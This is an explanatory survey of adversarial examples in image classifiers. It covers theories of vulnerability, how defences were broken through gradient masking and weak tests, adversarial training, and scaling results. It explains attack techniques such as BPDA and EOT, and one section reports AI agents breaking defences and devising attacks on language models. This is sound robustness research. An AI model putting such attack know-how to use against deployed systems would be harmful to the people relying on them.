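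Another reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but the examples had the intended effect on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with next-class labels. Networks trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 2.5% for networks trained on the non-transferring images. The second group had mostly learned to match the visible content to the new labels, classifying dogs as frogs.

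Nakkiran also made a dataset of nearly all-black and all-white squares, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that those that do would remain even if the others were fixed.

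Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the perturbation also changed the outputs of four others with the same design and training. They counted an example as a bug if the change in those outputs was less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. By this measure, 39.6% of successful examples were bugs at a perturbation budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are also easier to undo. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of non-transferring examples to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

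The useful patterns may not be properties of the images alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and trained networks on each set by several methods. With ordinary labelled training, networks trained on the non-robust set reached 64.5% of the accuracy of those trained on the original images. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, they reached only 7.4%. The robust set gave 88.0% with labelled training and 77.5% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general facts about what an image contains.

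Ilyas and colleagues tried to improve robustness by removing the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training.

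Crawford and colleagues built a similar dataset, but the network trained on it had only 2.0% robust accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks exploited non-robust features rather than bugs. The network had found these new features in images that were supposed to have none. A training set therefore doesn't determine by itself which features a network will learn.

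### The shape of the region for each class

Some explanations start from the regions of image space that a classifier assigns to each class. Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple case that Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied. The two classes were points on concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, although these were too rare for random testing to find.

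Several theorists have proved that, for certain kinds of data, any classifier's boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues object that this can't fully explain why photograph classifiers are easy to fool, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust ones.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at how many dimensions each region has. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

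(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The table compares photographs of one class with the images that three undefended models assign to a class. CLIP, the third model, matches images with written descriptions, so Salvatore and colleagues used a high similarity score instead of 90% confidence.

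| Model | Total dimensions | Photographs of one class | Model's manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

Nearly all the sampled images look like noise to a person. CLIP's manifold was just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

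Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the region for one class has many dimensions, it passes close to every image, including images of other classes. They calculate the distance for a simplified case in which the region is an ellipsoid. Each dimension of image space that the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072.

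They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of their classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from those classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

The sampling method may account for part of the correlation. Each run starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, the run stops after a tiny change and the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A high participation ratio and a short distance could both be signs of a fragile network rather than causes of its fragility. Nobody had trained these 18 networks to reduce the dimension of their manifolds, which would test the explanation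 more directly.

### More features than dimensions

A network can also be vulnerable because of how it stores information. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in that space. A layer with 512 numbers can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers.

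Features whose directions overlap inside a network interfere with each other. Suppose a network stores three classes in a plane, as arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is cos 120°, or −0.5, so adding 0.2 units of evidence for class B lowers the score for class A by 0.1, even though the evidence for A hasn't changed. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up.

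*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested this in a toy network. The input contains evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could check that an attack hadn't changed the true answer. The network must compress the input into fewer than k dimensions. The researchers derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the one that PGD found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions. Attacks also transferred between networks more often when the networks arranged their classes similarly, with the rate rising from 5% to 98%.

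An independent replication found the same trends. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 100% with two classes to 18.7% with eight. Some other numbers were quite different. With ten classes in five dimensions, the replication measured 70.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.2% in the paper. They differed because the original code lacked the random starting points and restarts that the paper describes.

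The match between PGD and theory is weaker evidence than it looks. The main toy network is linear, so a gradient attack on it moves towards the best perturbation whether or not the features overlap. In the replication, the match was equally close when every class had its own direction, even though the attack then failed to change the label. The fall in robust accuracy as more classes share the same space is better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

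In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions using a toy network that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a network's overlapping features, on versions of ResNet-18 with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions more accurately, which suggests that these had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that reducing it would make an image classifier robust.

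### Texture instead of shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ImageNet classifiers make mistakes because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. People usually label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "cat", while a standard network usually labels it "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They then tested a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. When its answer matched one of the two, it matched the shape about 81% of the time, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

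The idea fits well with non-robust features, because a small perturbation can alter fine texture. But the robustness improvement that Ilyas and colleagues cite from this work was on certain common corruptions, not on attacks designed against the network.

A higher shape bias also may not be enough to make a classifier robust. The conflict test shows which cue determines the label, but not how the network detects that cue. A network could recognise a cat's outline by combining many faint edge signals, and an attacker could change all of them slightly. Even the dataset that Crawford and colleagues built from a robust network's features produced a fragile network under ordinary training. Repainting photographs removes one unwanted cue but doesn't stop a network from finding others.

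### Do adversarial examples fool people?

Adversarial perturbations can affect people too, even though a person by definition still sees the original class in an adversarial example. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They built perturbations that fooled several networks at once, showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more errors on the perturbed images than on the originals. The short exposure leaves little time for a second look, so the result may apply only to the first stage of human vision.

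In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two grey levels. The bias in this forced choice was slight, and nobody mistook a vase for a cat, but a perturbation of that size often causes a network to make that kind of mistake.

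Larger perturbations can change what people see. Davis describes experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 30. Viewers saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, and the perturbations changed their judgements as well as the classifiers'. Random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on people. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, more than four times the length of the largest perturbations. But a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the image, changes every colour value by almost 20 grey levels, about five times the standard ImageNet limit.

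These experiments support the idea that human vision is much more robust than an ordinary classifier, but they can't show how robust it is. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but has no equivalent for a brain. Every perturbation in these studies came from artificial networks, so the tests on people were transfer attacks. Such attacks can badly overstate robustness, as they did for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. Human accuracy might also be lower under a white-box attack, if one were possible.

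Human vision may still be a good model to copy. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks strongly affected people, which suggests that those networks had learned some of the features that people use. But the networks learned them by training on attacks, not by imitating the eye or the way children learn to see, so this result doesn't show whether imitation would make a network robust. That would need the same white-box tests as any other defence.

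## How can a defence look strong and still fail?

A robust accuracy figure is reliable only if the attack used to measure it was strong. When researchers re-test published defences, they often find that the original attack failed for some technical reason and that a better one succeeds.

### Two reviews of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the original papers had set. They couldn't weaken the other two, adversarial training (training on attacks against the model itself) and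 a close variant of it.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers tested their defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from the main machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Most added no robustness. The attacks used only well-known techniques, so the defences' own authors could have found the same weaknesses.

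Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the count is not a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they had selected, and all but one of the original teams acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining team didn't reply.

The table shows eight defences from the two reviews, all tested with a budget of about 8 grey levels. The random-resizing figures are for ImageNet images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The others are for CIFAR-10.

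| Defence | How it works | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads each image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Alters the image to make it more probable under a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
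| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each predict one digit of a code | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class around a fixed centre | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others and averages the scores | about 57% | 43.9% |

### Steps with no useful gradient

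Most of these defences looked strong because of gradient masking: the adversarial examples were still there, but the gradient didn't lead to them.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier labels an image "cat" when 4a − 3b is positive. An attacker can change its label for the image (0.50, 0.60) to "dog" by moving each pixel by 0.03. If the classifier first rounds each pixel to two decimal places, a tiny change to a pixel leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the image. But the classifier still labels (0.47, 0.63) "dog".

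Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the classifier unchanged to get its output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Rounded pixels are almost equal to the originals, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The result is (4, −3) again, and the attack works. Athalye and colleagues used the same approximation against JPEG compression.

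Thermometer encoding compares a colour value with a series of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold that the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. In their attack, Athalye and colleagues replaced this jump with a gradual ramp. Without adversarial training, the encoding had 50% robust accuracy in the original test and 0% under their attack.

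PixelDefend does have a gradient, but it passes through so many rounds of computation that it can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. If each of 100 rounds halved it, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it would remain. BPDA works here too, because PixelDefend's output is similar to its input.

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to make the gradient useless to attackers. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can alter which outputs a layer keeps, which makes the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image.

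### Randomness

Some defences change each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient is different every time. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random changes t:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is 4, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. A single sample has the wrong sign 42% of the time, so an attack that relies on one sample is not much better than guessing. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 2, and the sign is wrong about 2% of the time.

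Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, had dismissed an attack that accounts for many random choices at once as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT). For every image they tested, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong label ten times out of ten.

An attacker facing a randomised defence has to average gradients over many random choices at every step. The original ME-Net test restarted the attack several times, but each step used the gradient from a single random choice of pixels. Averaging over 40 choices per step lowered ME-Net's accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. The original test of mixup inference ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which rarely produces a working perturbation if the individual ones fail.

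Randomness can itself be a weakness. One of the 13 defences gave the wrong label to an unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

### Saturated outputs and the wrong loss

Large gaps between logits can make the cross-entropy loss nearly flat, as happened in the Max-Mahalanobis defence. Its highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which gives the other classes a confidence of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Dividing the logits by a constant to shrink these gaps lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then changed the loss to the distance between the network's output and the centre of a wrong class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

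The error-correcting codes had a similar problem, because the software passed the scores through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used the difference between logits as the loss, which lowered accuracy from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes five times brought accuracy below 5%.

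An attack can also fail because it has the wrong goal, even with a good gradient. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do without changing the label by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right. Their attack picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score above all the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

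### Tests that an undefended model would pass

A defence can also look strong without gradient masking if the test is too easy. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.02 can lower the score only from 0.20 to 0.06, so the label stays "cat" even with no defence. The same happens if an attack has a budget of 0.03 but stops after two steps of 0.01.

One of the 13 defences, which trained a group of networks to differ in how they scored the wrong classes, had 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. But the attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, a colour value could reach its limit only if all ten steps went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

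| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 short steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Add an attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeat the added attack | 0% |

Testers can check for these problems by running the same attack on an undefended model. If that model also keeps much of its accuracy, the test can't show that the defence helps. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. They write that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 generally stop improving within 1,000 steps.

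A defence can look strong when it is compared with the wrong undefended model. Mixup inference seemed to add about 15 percentage points of robust accuracy to a network that had already had a form of adversarial training. In a re-test, the network's robust accuracy with mixup inference was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above its 42.5% without mixup inference.

Some defences made adversarial training less effective. A network with both ME-Net and adversarial training had 32% accuracy in the re-test, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone had more than 40%. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

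ME-Net did have some effect even without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues took a version trained only on reconstructed images, removed its random step and attacked the remaining network directly, but they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%.

### Warning signs

Both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list results that suggest an attack isn't working properly:

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** More steps should find at least as many adversarial examples, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
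- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the original white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model. Random sampling should not find examples that a gradient attack misses either.
- **Accuracy doesn't fall to zero as the budget grows.** The error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. Their inventors took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have reached zero.

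Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct check. The tester keeps most of the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack on this new model, where any failure must be due to a weakness in the attack. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check on the multi-resolution defence whose robustness AutoAttack had overestimated, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

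A large gap between two similar attacks is also suspicious. In the original test of one detector of adversarial examples, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time when its loss was cross-entropy and more than 32% when its loss was the difference between logits. Tramèr and colleagues expected a gap of a few percentage points, so they read the code. The attack changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. When the network was confident, the gradient of cross-entropy was often 0.00001 or less, so the image hardly changed.

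Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy their whole checklist. Re-tests can also contain mistakes. In the first version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues accidentally allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can design the attacks instead. An AI agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark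 includes 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that a Google course had rewritten as exercises.

The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4, scored similarly on the exercises (75% and 79%) but differed more on the real defences (13% and 30%).

An earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows where the agents got stuck. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form. It computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. When PGD failed because of gradient masking, the agent never found a fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. The models kept calling functions that this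 version doesn't have.

These scores probably understate what current models can do. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. But *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

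Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because a few of the real defences are forms of adversarial training. For example, the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken.

### Four questions to ask about a defence

1. **Which budget did the authors use?** They should give the norm and the pixel scale, and show how accuracy changes as the budget grows. A good result at one grey level may disappear at eight.
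2. **Which attack did they run?** The number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss all matter. If the authors ran several attacks, they should count an image as robust only if it survived every one.
3. **What baseline did they compare it with?** The fairest baseline is the same network without the defence, under the same attack. Comparisons with older defences should use re-tested results. If a defence first reported 99% and a later attack lowered it to 80%, the number to beat is 80%.
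4. **Did they adapt the attack to the defence?** The attack should target the whole system, including any random or image-cleaning steps. AutoAttack alone isn't enough. Methods that change only the training images usually need less adaptation, since they leave an ordinary network to attack, but the tester still has to check the loss and the number of steps.

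## How much does training on adversarial examples help, and what does it cost?

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and only adversarial training and a close variant of it held up. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. Almost every network near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard was trained this way.

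### The objective and one training step

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018, used PGD instead and wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network with those weights, and E for the average over training images x and their labels y. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss the most, and in the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. With ε set to zero, this is ordinary training.

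PGD gives an approximate answer to the inner problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10. With the simplest loss, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 training images and their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Give each image a random perturbation within 8/255, then run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255.
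3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Discard the perturbed images and attack the updated network with the next batch.

In the earlier example, an attack on the two-pixel classifier s = 4a − 3b lowered the score of the cat image (0.50, 0.60) from 0.20 to −0.01, which changed the label to "dog". A training step on the attacked image, with "cat" as the correct answer, might change the weights to 4.24 and −2.68. The original image then scores 0.51, and the worst change of 0.03 per pixel lowers this only to 0.30. A real network has to fit many images at once, and an adjustment that protects one cat image may cause the network to misclassify a dog image.

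Some researchers question whether training should focus on the worst case. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead try to raise the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label correct. They generate several attacked versions of an image and give less weight to those with the highest loss. In the simplest setting, versions with losses of 1 and 3 would get weights of 88% and 12%. Their method consistently improved this probability, but it gives less weight to the rare perturbations that robust accuracy depends on.

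### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced a popular variant, TRADES, in 2019. It separates accuracy from stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the network's confidences on the clean and attacked images. The divergence is zero if the confidences are identical and grows as they differ more. The parameter β sets the weight of the second term.

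Suppose two networks classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". Network A is more confident on the clean image, but its confidence falls further under attack.

| Network | Confidence in "cat", clean | Confidence in "cat", attacked | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Network A has the lower loss when β is 1, and network B has the lower loss when β is 5. A high β therefore favours networks whose predictions change little under attack, even if they are less confident on clean images.

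Putting more weight on stability doesn't always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied this weight, β, for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and was highest at β = 3.

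TRADES can also cause gradient masking under some settings, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing. A network trained with it therefore needs the same checks as any other defence.

### The cost of each step, and how cheaper training collapses

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Roughly, running a batch through the network takes one unit of computation, tracing the gradient back to the pixels takes another, and computing the gradient for the weights takes one more, so an ordinary iteration takes three units. Each attack step takes only two, because it doesn't need the weight gradients, so ten steps take 20. TRADES then updates the weights using both the clean and the attacked images, which takes another six. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the computation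 of an ordinary iteration.

Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step would reduce the computation to five units with the simplest loss, less than twice as much as ordinary training needs. But the network can learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it reached 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.3%, so the FGSM attack made the images easier to classify. This can happen because the attacker uses the correct label to compute an FGSM perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

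This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can be sudden. A network's accuracy under PGD may rise normally to around 40% and then fall almost to zero within a single pass through the training images. FGSM accuracy stays high, so a developer who monitors only that will miss the collapse. During the collapse, the loss becomes sharply curved around each image. The gradient at the starting point then no longer shows where the loss is highest, and FGSM's single step produces an image that the network still classifies correctly. PGD still finds adversarial examples because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

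Developers can test with PGD during training and stop before the collapse. They can also make it less likely by starting FGSM from a random point or increasing the perturbation budget gradually. When one-step training doesn't collapse, it can work reasonably well. *Fast is better than free*, a 2020 paper, used FGSM with random starts to train a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of the much larger PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

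### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has changed over time, using RobustBench's figures. WideResNets are a family of image networks, and the two numbers after the name are the network's depth and width.

| Year | Main change | WideResNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on PGD examples | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
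| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of the improvement after 2019 seems to come from data. The 2020 project also trained a WideResNet-70-16 without extra images, which reached 57.14%. The 2023 project scored 13.5 points higher with the same design and 50 million generated images, although it also changed other parts of the training. PreActResNet-18, a far smaller network, reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images, slightly more than the WideResNet trained without extra images.

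The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch but kept the network and training length the same. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, their transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Transformers usually need a lot of data even in ordinary training, so the effect may be smaller for other networks.

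More data helps because adversarial training is prone to a second kind of overfitting, called robust overfitting. A network trained on CIFAR-10 sees each of the 50,000 training images many times. Its accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving, but its accuracy on attacked test images eventually starts to fall, often soon after the developer first reduces the size of the weight updates. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden failure to resist stronger attacks, robust overfitting is gradual and happens even when the training attack is strong.

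The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them regularly during training and keeps the version of the network that classifies them best. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a 2020 paper, used this method with PGD training, and its network has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES. That network was twice as wide as the one in the 2018 entry, so early stopping may not explain the whole nine-point improvement. But the result suggests that some of the apparent progress in training methods came from stopping training at a better time.

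### What scaling studies predict

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted the networks' TRADES loss on attacked test images to a formula:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

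N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

According to the fitted formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for its training budget, and developers should increase network size and data at roughly the same rate. A network with 79 million weights, trained with about the same computation, then beat the 2023 network, which had 267 million, by almost a percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 73.71% record by scaling up further.

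The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the record network. The prediction is fragile because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that network designs and training methods stay the same. All the networks in the study were WideResNets.

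Bartoldson and colleagues argue that 90% is also roughly the human level. Three members of their team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, the three averaged 90.46% on the full attacked test set. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

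This conflicts with the reason for choosing 8/255, which was that no perturbation within that budget should change an image's true class. Three viewers from one laboratory are too few to give a reliable human figure, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at the viewers. But even a perfect classifier would score below 100% if some of the perturbed test images no longer match their labels.

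### The records in 2026

The 2024 network still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bunzel noted in July that the newest model anywhere on RobustBench dated from 2024.

Wu and colleagues reported higher robust accuracy, 74.97%, along with 95.76% clean accuracy. They trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 2,000 or so. Their network is not on the leaderboard, and the robust accuracy comes from their own AutoAttack test. Because the network is not a WideResNet, the result suggests that the 2024 scaling formula doesn't set a limit for other designs.

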